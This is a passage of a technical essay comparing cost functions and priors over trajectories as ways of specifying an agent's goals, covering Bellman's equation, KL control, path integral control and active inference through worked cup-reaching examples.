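# Cost Functions and Priors over Trajectories as Ways of Specifying an Agent's Goals

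## Background: trajectories, costs and probabilities

A cost function and a prior over trajectories are two ways of specifying an agent's goals. A cost function assigns a number to what happens, and the agent tries to keep that number low. A prior over trajectories is a probability distribution over whole courses of events that gives the desired ones high probability, and the agent acts to bring them about. Control engineers, economists and researchers on human movement have mostly used cost functions. The use of priors to specify goals comes chiefly from active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that perception and action both serve to make an agent's observations fit its model of the world. Friston argued in 2011 and 2012 that priors can replace cost functions. In 2015 the philosopher Andy Clark argued that priors can specify everything cost functions can, and more.

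A cost function describes how good each trajectory is, while a prior describes how likely it is. The mathematics behind both is fairly simple, and most of it can be explained with the example of a person reaching for a cup.

### Reaching for a cup

The person at the table is the *agent*, though a robot arm could be one too. The *state* is whatever affects what happens next, here the angles and speeds of the joints, the position of the cup, and the tea in it. The agent usually can't access the state directly and has only *observations* that depend on it, such as an image on the retina or a signal from a stretched muscle. An *action* is what the agent does at one moment, in this case a set of muscle commands. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results from following the policy from the start of the reach to the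 end. The word "policy" causes some confusion because writers on active inference often use it for a fixed sequence of actions, as *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) does.

Many trajectories end with the hand around the cup. The elbow can be high or low and the hand fast or slow, and the body has far more muscles than independent ways for its joints to move. How the nervous system settles on one of the movements that would reach the goal is known as the degrees of freedom problem. People's reaches are fairly regular. Morasso (2022), in *A Vexing Question in Motor Control*, describes reaches across a flat surface in which the hand travels nearly straight and its speed rises and falls in a single bell-shaped curve, while the joint rotations differ a good deal with the starting point and direction. The goal of getting the cup does not determine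 these details, so something else has to rank the successful reaches or make one of them more probable than the rest.

### Costs and the cost-to-go

A cost function ranks trajectories. Reward and utility are cost with the sign reversed, so an agent that minimizes cost maximizes reward. Todorov (2006), in *Optimal Control Theory*, uses air travel as an example. The state is the traveller's current city, the action is a flight, the cost is the ticket price, and the problem is to reach a given city for the smallest total. For arm movements, researchers have used muscular energy or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as the cost.

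Suppose a milk jug stands between the hand and the cup. The hand can rise over the jug, which costs 3 units of effort, and then drop to the cup for 1, a total of 4. Or it can slide along the table to the base of the jug for 1 and then go around it to the cup for 5, a total of 6. An agent that considered only the cost of its next move would slide, even though that path has the higher total cost.

To avoid this the agent needs the *cost-to-go*, the lowest expected cost that remains to pay from a given state onwards. (Its negative is the *value* of the state.) The cost-to-go is 0 at the cup, 1 above the jug and 5 at the foot of the jug. At the start, the agent adds the cost of each possible move to the cost-to-go of the state where that move ends, gets 3 + 1 and 1 + 5, and takes the smaller sum. The mathematician Richard Bellman made this step into a general equation in the 1950s:

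$$v(x) = \min_{u} \big\{\, c(x,u) + \mathbb{E}[\,v(x')\,] \,\big\}$$

In this equation, $v(x)$ is the cost-to-go from state $x$, $u$ is an action, $c(x,u)$ is its immediate cost, and $x'$ is the next state. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the possible next states, since the result of an action may be uncertain. Because $v$ appears on both sides, the calculation starts at the goal and works backwards. It relies on a fact Todorov calls obvious, that if you remove the first step of the best route, the rest is still the best route from where it begins.

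Once the agent has $v$, it can act optimally by choosing greedily, one step at a time, because the cost-to-go already contains everything about the future that matters for the present choice. Computing $v$ is harder. When trajectories can loop back to earlier states, a single backward pass no longer works, and the usual methods guess $v$ and repeatedly improve the guess. Todorov notes that for continuous movements, the only numerical methods guaranteed to find $v$ divide the state space into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables.

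Bellman's equation in this form also needs costs that add up moment by moment. A *state cost* does this by scoring each moment separately, including the action taken then, and summing the scores. A *trajectory cost* scores the whole course of events at once and need not be a sum of separate scores. For example, a rule about an open notebook on a table might add no cost the first time a hand crosses it, but add 10 if the hand crosses it again. Whether the 10 applies depends on the hand's earlier movements, which can't be determined from its current position.

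Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, give the conditions under which a Bellman-type recursion holds. Some summary of the past must be enough to predict the next state, the total score must break down into steps, and the agent's way of averaging over uncertainty must be compatible with both. When a condition fails, adding information to the state can often restore it. In the notebook example, adding a count of crossings is enough, because the 10 then becomes an ordinary cost of a single step. This makes the set of states larger. If the cost depended on every detail of the path, the agent might have to remember the entire path.

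### Probabilities

We need probabilities because the agent rarely knows the state for certain. In this literature, a "belief" is just a probability distribution, whether or not anyone would put it into words.

The *prior* is the distribution before an observation. Suppose the cup is full of hot tea with probability 0.8 and empty with probability 0.2. The *likelihood* is the probability of an observation given the state. Suppose also that a full cup shows no steam a quarter of the time, and an empty cup never shows any. The person then sees no steam. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each state, which gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for a full cup and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for an empty one. It then divides each product by their sum, 0.4. The result is the *posterior*, the distribution after the observation, which is 0.5 for each state. The sum is easy to compute with two states. *Unveiling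 the Aha! moment*, which models insight using active inference, points out that in most practical cases it runs over so many states that nobody can compute it, so agents have to approximate.

The 0.4 is the probability the agent assigned in advance to seeing no steam. The *surprisal* of an observation is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, here −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. An observation with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6, and one with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0.

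A *generative model* is the agent's probabilistic description of how hidden states change and produce its observations. For a single look at the cup, it consists of four probabilities: 0.6 for full with steam, 0.2 for full without steam, 0 for empty with steam and 0.2 for empty without steam. A model suitable for reaching also needs the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

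The *KL divergence* measures how far one distribution departs from another, and it is zero only when they agree. To get it, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome, and average these logarithms using the probabilities of the first distribution. From the posterior (0.5 and 0.5) to the prior (0.8 and 0.2) the result is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.22.$$

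The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and exchanging them gives 0.19. It is infinite if the second distribution gives probability zero to an outcome that can happen under the first, so a prior that rules out an outcome altogether imposes a very strong condition.

The same applies to trajectories. A prior over the two reaches might give 0.88 to the movement over the jug and 0.12 to the movement round it, making their surprisals about 0.13 and 2.12. These differ by about 2, as do the costs of 4 and 6, because the probabilities come from an exponential relation between cost and probability that Todorov used in later work to connect control with estimation. Under this relation, a less probable trajectory has a higher cost.

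Ordinarily, a prior describes how likely various things are, and the agent revises it when the evidence goes against it. A prior over trajectories that encodes a goal is unusual because the agent acts to make the trajectory fit the prior. If the hand is somewhere the prior makes unlikely, the agent moves the hand instead of revising the prior.

### Where the question came from

Friston's 2011 article in *Neuron*, "What is optimal about motor control?", addressed how one reach is selected from the many possible ones. Optimal control selects it with a cost function. Friston instead used prior beliefs about the trajectory, which can themselves favour movements with little jerk. In 2012 Friston, Spyridon Samothrakis and Read Montague generalised the idea in "Active inference and agency: optimal control without cost functions", where costs and rewards become prior beliefs about which states follow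 which and where the sequence ends.

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) gave a reason for the change in a companion paper from the same year, *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* They argued that explaining behaviour by saying that it maximises value is close to a tautology if value is only the name for whatever optimal behaviour maximises. With a prior, one can ask how the agent came by it, although one can ask that about a cost function too, and a prior picked simply to reproduce the behaviour would explain no more. They said they wanted to accommodate optimal control within active inference, not to propose another way of implementing it, which is a milder aim than the phrase "without cost functions" suggests.

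Clark's essay "Embodied Prediction" (2015) introduced the proposal to philosophy. Its section 2.4, on how predictions absorb cost functions, covers in a few paragraphs nearly every point disputed since.

The basic claim is that for any policy that is optimal under some cost function, there should be prior beliefs that lead an agent to behave the same way. The agent expects to move between states as it would if it were minimising the cost, and its actions fulfil that expectation.

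Clark also claims that cost functions can be translated into priors, but that some priors have no matching cost function, because a reward function specifies points or peaks while a prior can specify a whole path. Friston and colleagues made the same point mathematically, arguing that a value function over states cannot produce the looping component of a movement such as walking or handwriting. These arguments depend largely on which kind of cost function is meant, since a trajectory cost also scores whole paths.

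Clark reports that many roboticists find explicit cost functions inflexible and biologically unrealistic. Clark adds that they may be too demanding to use during a movement, because the agent would have to solve difficult and often intractable equations as it moved.

On that last point, Friston had already conceded in the 2011 article that there is "no free lunch", because restating a control problem as an inference problem does not make it computationally easier. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2012) similarly conceded that one of their schemes, which does not use value functions, was less efficient at minimizing the total cost along the path.

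Researchers have not settled the matter since. Torresan and colleagues write that active inference "tries to dispense with the notion of reward", and they specify the goal with a *preference distribution* over desired states or observations, which is separate from the agent's model of how the world works. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) also describes active inference as a form of control that needs no explicit reward function. Yet the active inference controller in *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control* (2026) chooses its actions using an explicit task cost minus a bonus for expected information gain. Rosas and colleagues treat the choice as partly a matter of convention, because an expected return is a sum of probabilities multiplied by scores, and much can be shifted between the two without changing which policy is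 best.

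## Turning a cost function into a prior and back

The two reaches around the milk jug, with costs of 4 and 6, had probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The formula that links those costs to those probabilities solves a minimisation problem. An agent chooses a distribution $P$ over trajectories to minimise a combination of the expected cost and how far $P$ departs from the *base distribution*, $p_0$, which describes what the agent would do by default. The base distribution might consist of the movements that gravity and muscle noise produce on their own in a relaxed arm, or mostly of a commuter's usual way to work.

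### The derivation

If $C(\tau)$ is the cost of a trajectory $\tau$, the agent minimises

$$F(P) = \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,C(\tau) + \lambda \sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)}$$

The first sum is the expected cost and the second is the KL divergence of $P$ from $p_0$. The positive number $\lambda$ is the *temperature*, which here sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the default. Without this penalty, the agent would put all the probability on the lowest-cost trajectory.

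Since $C$ equals $-\lambda \ln e^{-C/\lambda}$, the cost can move inside the logarithm:

$$F(P) = \lambda \sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)\,e^{-C(\tau)/\lambda}}$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the denominators don't add up to 1. Let $Z$ be their sum, $\sum_\tau p_0(\tau)e^{-C(\tau)/\lambda}$. Dividing each denominator by $Z$ makes them a proper distribution, and the correction comes out as a separate term:

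$$F(P) = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P \,\Big\|\, \frac{p_0\,e^{-C/\lambda}}{Z}\right) - \lambda \ln Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on $P$, and the divergence is smallest when the two distributions agree, so the minimum is at

$$P(\tau) = \frac{p_0(\tau)\,e^{-C(\tau)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

and the lowest possible value of $F$ is $-\lambda\ln Z$. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the same steps for a single decision. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, reach the same answer by setting a derivative to zero while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1.

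To go back from the prior to the cost, take logarithms and rearrange:

$$C(\tau) = -\lambda \ln\frac{P(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)} - \lambda\ln Z$$

The final term is the same for every trajectory, so it doesn't affect their ranking. With a flat base and a temperature of 1, the cost of a trajectory is its surprisal plus a constant. In *Deriving time-averaged active inference from control principles*, Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2022) start with a "reference model", a distribution over the states a controller should bring about, and define the cost of a state as its surprisal under that model. They add that such a cost can represent any control objective, though costs can only be converted to probabilities if $Z$ is finite.

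An exponential is a good choice partly because costs add while probabilities multiply, and exponentials turn sums into products, as Todorov points out in *Parallels between sensory and motor information processing*. A two-step movement with costs of 1 and 2 has a total cost of 3, and $e^{-1} \times e^{-2} = e^{-3}$. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010) note in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* that some earlier researchers instead made probabilities proportional to rewards. Under that rule, rewards of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Adding 10 to both rewards changes the probabilities to 0.54 and 0.46, even though the difference between the rewards is the same.

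Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, give another reason, which also explains the KL divergence. Suppose someone throws a die many times and reports only that the average was 2. Many sequences of throws have this average, and the most typical mix of ones, twos and so on is the one that the most sequences produce. In that mix, each extra dot multiplies the probability by the same factor, about 0.53. If the die is loaded to begin with, the same reasoning selects the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original odds. Replacing dots with costs gives the formula for $P$. In this version the reported average determines the temperature, so nobody chooses it.

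### Three routes to the cup

Suppose a hand can take a direct route to a cup at a cost of 1, a high route at a cost of 2, or a long route at a cost of 4. The base is uniform, so each route has a default probability of 1/3. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018. Dividing each by their sum, 0.522, gives the middle column of probabilities:

| Route | Cost | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
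|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| High | 2 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Long | 4 | under 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

At low temperatures nearly all the probability goes to the cheapest route, and at high temperatures the distribution stays close to the base.

At $\lambda = 1$ the mixture has an expected cost of 1.36 and a divergence of 0.38 from the base, for a total of about 1.75. This is lower than the total for always taking the direct route or for keeping the default. Always taking the direct route lowers the expected cost to 1 but has a divergence of $\ln 3$, or 1.10, for a total of 2.10. Keeping the default has no divergence, so its total is its expected cost of 2.33.

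The reverse translation recovers the costs. Dividing each probability by 1/3 and taking the negative logarithm gives −0.75, 0.25 and 2.25. Adding 1.75, which is $-\ln Z$, gives the original costs of 1, 2 and 4.

The most probable trajectory need not have the lowest cost, because its probability also depends on the base. Suppose the hand takes the high route 80% of the time out of habit, and each of the other two routes 10% of the time. At $\lambda = 1$ the high route still has a probability of 0.74, while the lower-cost direct route has only 0.25. At $\lambda = 0.25$ the direct route gets 0.87. Recovering the costs from $P$ therefore requires knowing both the base and the temperature. An observer who wrongly assumed a uniform base would mistake the habit for a lower cost.

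That observer's cost function would still produce the right $P$, though. A uniform base with the cost $C - \lambda\ln p_0$ gives the same distribution as the original base with the cost $C$. So the split between default and cost is partly a matter of convention, unless something outside the formula fixes the default. No finite cost can give positive probability to a trajectory whose base probability is zero.

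### What the scale of a cost adds

Adding 10 to each of the three costs multiplies every exponential by the same number, which cancels when you divide by $Z$, so the probabilities don't change. Doubling the costs to 2, 4 and 8, with a uniform base and $\lambda = 1$, changes the probabilities to 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. The direct route still has the lowest cost, but its probability is now higher.

Doubling every cost makes no difference in the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, where a utility function represents a person's choices between gambles. Suppose someone must choose between the high route for certain and a gamble that leads to the direct route with probability $p$ and to the long route otherwise. If the direct, high and long routes cost 1, 2 and 4, the person is indifferent when $p$ is 2/3. If they cost 2, 4 and 8, the answer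 is still 2/3. From such choices we can infer that the gap in cost between the direct and long routes is three times the gap between the direct and high routes, but not how big either gap is. A prior with a given base, however, fixes the size of each gap in units of $\lambda$.

This point came up in the comments on *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (Alexander, 2018) on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had asked what probability distribution could be equivalent to the goal "maximize paperclips", and how it would treat worlds with 5, 10 or 200 of them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that the probability of a world should be proportional to the exponential of its utility. Each extra paperclip might then make a world 10% more likely, or twice as likely if the agent wanted paperclips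 very badly.

The commenter vV_Vv objected that multiplying a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility by a positive number leaves the preferences the same but produces a different distribution. Christiano replied that behaviour requires "preferences + temperature", and that this was the difference between wanting something a little and wanting it a lot. Both were right, because a utility function alone doesn't determine a prior and the translation also needs a temperature. Christiano's first comment also suggested that the temperature determines how the agent trades paperclips against other kinds of surprise. If nothing else contributes to the agent's log-probabilities, the temperature may have little effect.

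Temperature can also change which plan is best. Kappen and colleagues put two hunters on a five-by-five grid with a hare in each corner and a stag in the middle. A hare is worth 2, and one hunter can catch it. The stag is worth 10, but only if both hunters reach it. The game lasts four steps, and by default the hunters wander at random. At a temperature of 10 each hunter goes for a hare, and at 0.1 they meet at the stag. To meet, both hunters must depart far from random wandering, and the penalty for that is too large at the high temperature. In larger games the switch became more abrupt and moved closer to a temperature of 1.

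### Gaussian priors and quadratic costs

Engineers often make costs quadratic, so that an error twice as large costs four times as much. The corresponding prior is a Gaussian. If a list of numbers $\tau$ describes the trajectory, for example the height of the hand at successive moments, a Gaussian prior with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has the form

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\tau-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\tau-\mu)\right)$$

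With a flat base, the reverse translation gives

$$C(\tau) = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\tau-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\tau-\mu) + \text{constant}$$

The mean is the target trajectory, and the weights on the errors are the inverse covariance multiplied by $\lambda$. Suppose the prior for the height of the hand halfway through a reach has a mean of 20 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm. At $\lambda = 1$, a height of 22 cm costs 0.5 and a height of 24 cm costs 2. A more confident prior makes the cost steeper, so with a standard deviation of 1 cm the same heights cost 2 and 8.

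The covariances between different moments matter too. Suppose two successive heights each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If the hand is 1 cm too high at both moments, the cost is 0.53. If it is 1 cm too high and then 1 cm too low, the cost is 10. The prior penalises the wobble far more than the steady error, though each error is the same size. Jerk is a linear function of the positions, so for a reach between two fixed points that starts and ends at rest, the sum of squared jerks similarly corresponds to a Gaussian prior that favours smooth trajectories. This is one way to write down the kind of prior belief that Friston proposed in 2011.

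Todorov works through a case with no movement, in which several muscles hold a joint at a desired torque. The cost is half the squared error in the torque, plus $r/2$ times the sum of the squared activations. The probabilistic version starts with a Gaussian prior over each activation, with mean 0 and variance $1/r$. Todorov then treats the desired torque as a measurement already made, with noise variance 1, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the activations. The posterior is proportional to the exponential of minus the cost, so the most probable activations are the ones with the lowest cost.

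For instance, let two identical muscles produce a torque equal to the sum of their activations, and let the desired torque be 3. With $r = 1$, the best activation for each is 1, which gives a torque of only 2. With $r = 0.1$, the prior variance is 10, each activation is 1.43, and the torque is 2.86. The decrease in $r$ can be read as a smaller penalty on effort or as making large activations more probable under the prior.

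In this example the base distribution acts as the prior in Bayes' rule, the exponential of minus the task cost acts as the likelihood, and $P$ is the posterior. Writers on control therefore often call $P$ a posterior, while Friston treats it as a prior. The mathematics is the same, but Friston's agent starts with $P$ as its expectation, while Todorov's has to calculate it from the task cost and the base distribution.

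The scale is also missing in the Gaussian case. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (Imohiosen, Watson and Peters, 2020) converts a quadratic cost into a Gaussian likelihood and identifies the factor between the cost weights and the inverse covariance as the key unknown. Rescaling the cost does not change the solution to the original control problem, but the inference needs a particular covariance. The method estimates the factor along with the trajectory.

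### From Kalman to KL control

Rudolf Kalman found the first link between control and estimation in 1960. He showed that the equations for optimal control of a linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs match those of the Kalman filter, which estimates the state of such a system from noisy measurements. According to Todorov, they match because both methods work by adding quadratics. Todorov had shown in 2008 that Kalman's duality does not extend beyond this setting, but that a different duality based on the exponential does.

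The exponential is older than its use in control. Kappen credits the logarithmic transformation to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger and says Wendell Fleming first used it in control theory in 1978. In the 2000s, Kappen and Todorov each used it to find a class of control problems in which Bellman's equation becomes linear.

Todorov's version has discrete steps. Instead of choosing a muscle command, the controller directly chooses a probability distribution over the next state. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains why this power needs a price: without one, the controller would just jump to the state with the lowest cost. The price is the KL divergence from the *passive dynamics*, which describe what the system does when left alone and serve as the base distribution. Todorov defines the desirability of a state as $z(x) = e^{-v(x)}$, where $v$ is the cost-to-go.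 With $q(x)$ for the state cost, $d(x'|x)$ for the passive dynamics and a temperature of 1, Bellman's equation turns into

$$z(x) = e^{-q(x)}\sum_{x'} d(x'|x)\,z(x')$$

The minimisation over actions has disappeared. Suppose a state has no cost of its own, and from it the system drifts with equal probability to a state with a cost-to-go of 1 or a state with a cost-to-go of 2. The desirabilities of those two states are 0.368 and 0.135. Multiplying these by the passive probabilities and normalising gives the optimal probabilities, 0.73 and 0.27. The desirability of the starting state is the average of the two desirabilities, 0.252, so its cost-to-go is 1.38. This is more than 1 because biasing the drift adds a control cost and the controller still doesn't always reach the better state.

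Kappen and colleagues applied the KL divergence to whole trajectories instead of pairs of neighbouring states, which gives the derivation at the start of this section. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* states that, within this class, optimising the policy, the transition probabilities or the distribution over trajectories is the same problem. Kappen and colleagues also connected the method to active inference, arguing that a free-energy scheme Friston and colleagues published in 2009 is a special case of KL control in which costs don't vary over time and there is no final deadline.

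### Path integrals and the price of control

*A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (Kappen, 2005) treats continuous motion. The system drifts, noise with variance $\nu$ disturbs it, and a control $u$ pushes it at a cost of $\frac{1}{2}Ru^2$ per unit of time. Kappen replaced the cost-to-go $J$ with $-\lambda\ln\psi$, where $\psi$ plays much the same role as Todorov's desirability. The function $\psi$ is then the average of $e^{-S/\lambda}$ over the paths the system would take with no control, where $S$ is a path's total cost apart from control. Physicists call a sum over paths like this a *path integral*. The best control is an average of the random kicks at the start of the uncontrolled paths, with more weight on paths with lower $S$.

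In this theory, noise acts as the temperature. Kappen's example is a particle that drifts towards a wall with two narrow slits, one on either side of the centre. With the noise and the weight on control effort both set to 1, the best policy steers the particle towards the middle until one unit of time before it reaches the wall, then picks a slit. Committing earlier wastes effort because noise may carry the particle towards one of the slits anyway. With less noise, the best policy commits sooner.

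But the transformation requires a restriction. In one dimension, the continuous form of Bellman's equation contains a term $-(J')^2/2R$ from the control and a term $\nu J''/2$ from the noise, where the primes are derivatives with respect to position. Substituting $J = -\lambda\ln\psi$ produces two nonlinear terms:

$$-\frac{\lambda^2}{2R}\left(\frac{\psi'}{\psi}\right)^2 + \frac{\lambda\nu}{2}\left(\frac{\psi'}{\psi}\right)^2$$

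They cancel only if $\lambda = R\nu$. In one dimension, some $\lambda$ always satisfies this. In several dimensions, the same $\lambda$ has to work in every direction, so the control weight matrix $R$ must be proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance $\nu$. The cost function must therefore penalize control less in directions with more noise.

The KL divergence leads to the same condition. During a short time $dt$, a push $u$ shifts the average position by $u\,dt$ and leaves the variance at $\nu\,dt$. The divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which here is $u^2dt/2\nu$. Multiplying by $\lambda$ gives a quadratic effort cost with $R = \lambda/\nu$. So if a robot arm has a noise variance of 4 sideways and 1 vertically, and $\lambda$ is 1, a push of strength 2 costs 0.5 per unit of time sideways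 and 2 vertically. If the motors use the same energy in both directions, no choice of $\lambda$ will make these costs match the energy used.

Where there is no noise, the theory allows no control either. As Todorov puts it, the controls can cause only those transitions that could have happened by chance. This is fairly natural for muscles, since motor noise enters through them too, but it prevents a designer from choosing how heavily energy use is penalized independently of the noise. *Path integral formulation of stochastic optimal control with generalized costs* (2014) extended the method to more kinds of cost and left relaxing the condition for future work. The standard form of the method in *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control* (2026) still has quadratic control costs, and noise and control that act in the same dimensions.

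### Control problems in general

Even when the costs are set correctly, the agent may be unable to produce $P$. Rawlik and colleagues give an example with one time step, in which a control shifts a position and Gaussian noise then disturbs it. If the noise variance is 1 and the state cost is half the squared distance from zero, then at $\lambda = 1$ the formula for $P$ gives a Gaussian with variance 1/2. The control can move the centre of the distribution but can't reduce the noise, so no policy can produce $P$. Rawlik and colleagues used the example to dispute a claim that Kappen's continuous-time solution applies unchanged to discrete steps.

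The same problem arises whenever chance affects the outcome. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether a reach costs 0 or 2. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula gives the zero-cost outcome a probability of 0.88, but the hand cannot bias the coin. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), control with a KL or entropy term is equivalent to exact inference when the dynamics are deterministic, and to variational inference when they are stochastic. Variational inference looks for the closest match within a restricted set of distributions, here those that keep the coin fair.

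Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, found a version of the translation without KL control's restrictions on noise and cost. They keep the real dynamics in both distributions and place the base on actions only. They also require a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. With a uniform base, every deterministic policy has the same divergence from the default, so only the expected cost affects the choice. In the three-route example at $\lambda = 1$, always taking the direct, high or long route has an expected cost of 1, 2 or 4, and the KL term adds 1.10 to each. The result is ordinary optimal control, which is as hard to solve as before.

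To make the problem easier, Rawlik and colleagues drop the requirement that the policy be deterministic, find the best stochastic policy, use it as the new base, and repeat. For the three routes at $\lambda = 1$, the probability of the direct route rises from 0.33 to 0.71, 0.88 and 0.95 over three rounds. Each round in effect adds the costs once more, so $n$ rounds give the same distribution as one round from the original base at temperature $\lambda/n$. Rawlik and colleagues proved that, for problems with a fixed end, the expected cost converges to the minimum as long as the initial policy gives every action some probability. Repetition therefore removes the effect of the temperature, along with the strength of preference that the exponential had added.

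## Three ways to act on a prior, and why they disagree

An agent with a prior over trajectories still needs a rule for turning that prior into actions. It could aim for the most probable trajectories, try to produce each trajectory with its prior probability, or assume that the goal will be met and infer which actions lead there. These rules can lead to opposite actions from the same prior.

Let $P$ be the prior and $Q$ the distribution over trajectories that the agent's policy actually produces, including the effects of chance. *Maximising* means choosing the policy with the highest expected log-probability:

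$$\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\ln P(\tau)$$

*Matching* means choosing the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the prior, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$.

*Conditioning* adds an event $G$, "the goal is met", to the agent's model. This event has probability $e^{-C(\tau)/\lambda}$ on a trajectory with cost $C(\tau)$. (If some costs are negative, subtracting the lowest cost from all of them keeps the probability at or below 1.) The agent treats $G$ as observed and takes action $u$ in state $x$ with probability $p(u\,|\,x,G)$. Researchers call this *planning as inference* or *control as inference*. As in Todorov's muscle example, the posterior is $P$ again, so an agent that conditions takes its action probabilities directly from the prior.

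### Maximising and matching

Suppose the prior gives 0.7 to picking up a cup by the handle and 0.3 to picking it up by the rim, and the agent can do either reliably. The log-probabilities are −0.36 and −1.20. A maximiser uses the handle every time, because any use of the rim lowers the average log-probability. A matcher uses the handle 70% of the time and the rim 30%, which brings the divergence from the prior to zero.

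The difference between them is the entropy of $Q$, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = -\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\ln P(\tau) - H(Q), \qquad H(Q) = -\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\ln Q(\tau)$$

A matcher therefore maximises expected log-probability plus entropy. Always using the handle has an expected log-probability of −0.36 and no entropy, so its total is −0.36. The 70/30 mixture has an expected log-probability of −0.61, but its entropy is 0.61, so its total is 0.

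Temperature affects only the matcher here. With a flat base, halving the temperature changes the matcher's split from 70/30 to 84/16, while the maximiser keeps using the handle. Christiano's remark that behaviour requires "preferences + temperature" is therefore true of matching, but not of a maximiser with a flat base.

In *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) call maximising an evidence objective and matching a divergence objective. They ran a simulation in which the desired distribution had two peaks, at 1 and 4, and the agent could shape its expected outcomes freely. Maximising produced a sharp spike at the highest point of the desired distribution, while matching reproduced both peaks almost exactly. The two rules agree if the desired distribution has just one very narrow peak.

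Matching might also explain a well-known oddity in human choices. When one option wins 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time, though they would win more by never choosing it. Millidge and colleagues argue that this need not be simply irrational, since minimising a divergence produces the same behaviour and the extra exploration may help in a changing environment. A matcher does behave this way if its desired distribution gives the two choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but if the distribution instead gives winning a probability of 0.9, always choosing the better option already matches it.

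### The direction of the divergence

In the comments on Alexander's post, Christiano wrote that maximising expected log-probability is exactly the same as maximising expected utility. vV_Vv replied with a counterexample in which the world can end up in state 0, with a utility of 0.001, or state 1, with a utility of 0. Action A leads to state 0 with probability 0.99 and action B with probability 0.5, so A has the higher expected utility. The exponential formula gives a prior of 0.50025 for state 0 and 0.49975 for state 1. vV_Vv took the logarithm of each state's probability under an action, averaged them using the prior as weights, and got −2.31 for A and −0.69 for B, so B is better by this calculation.

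Christiano's claim holds if we take the average in the other direction, weighting the logarithm of each state's prior by how often the action produces that state. Then A is better by about 0.0005. vV_Vv acknowledged this but objected that people don't normally do inference in that direction.

Matching chooses B in either direction. The prior is nearly flat, so B's even split almost reproduces it, while the divergence of A's outcomes from the prior is 0.64. The preference of 0.001 is far too small to outweigh the entropy B creates. Christiano agreed that the formulation favours actions that generate a lot of entropy, and suggested instead taking the exponential of the *expected* utility of each sequence of actions, so that randomness in the world no longer counts in an action's favour.

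The effect of direction on matching is easier to see with a stronger preference. If the prior gives state 0 a probability of 0.8, the divergences are:

| Action | Probability of state 0 | KL(Q‖P) | KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Now $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ favours A and $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ favours B. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ uses the agent's own outcome probabilities as weights, so it heavily penalises causing outcomes that are improbable under the prior. This counts against B, which leads to state 1 half the time when the prior gives it 20%. $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ uses the prior's probabilities as weights, so it heavily penalises failing to cause outcomes that are probable under the prior. This counts against A, which leads to state 1 only 1% of the time.

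The reversed order is useful in control, though. In their formulation of control as inference, Imohiosen and colleagues put the desired distribution first, then let it consist of a single desired state. $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is then the surprisal of that state under the agent's model, so minimising it makes the goal as probable as possible. This treats the goal like an observation that the model should fit. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ would be infinite for any policy with some chance of missing the goal, so it couldn't distinguish a policy that is nearly certain to succeed from a hopeless one.

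### Conditioning and good luck

When each action's outcome is certain, conditioning gives the same answer as matching. In the cup example, an agent that conditions on the goal also uses the handle 70% of the time. The two methods give different answers when outcomes depend on chance.

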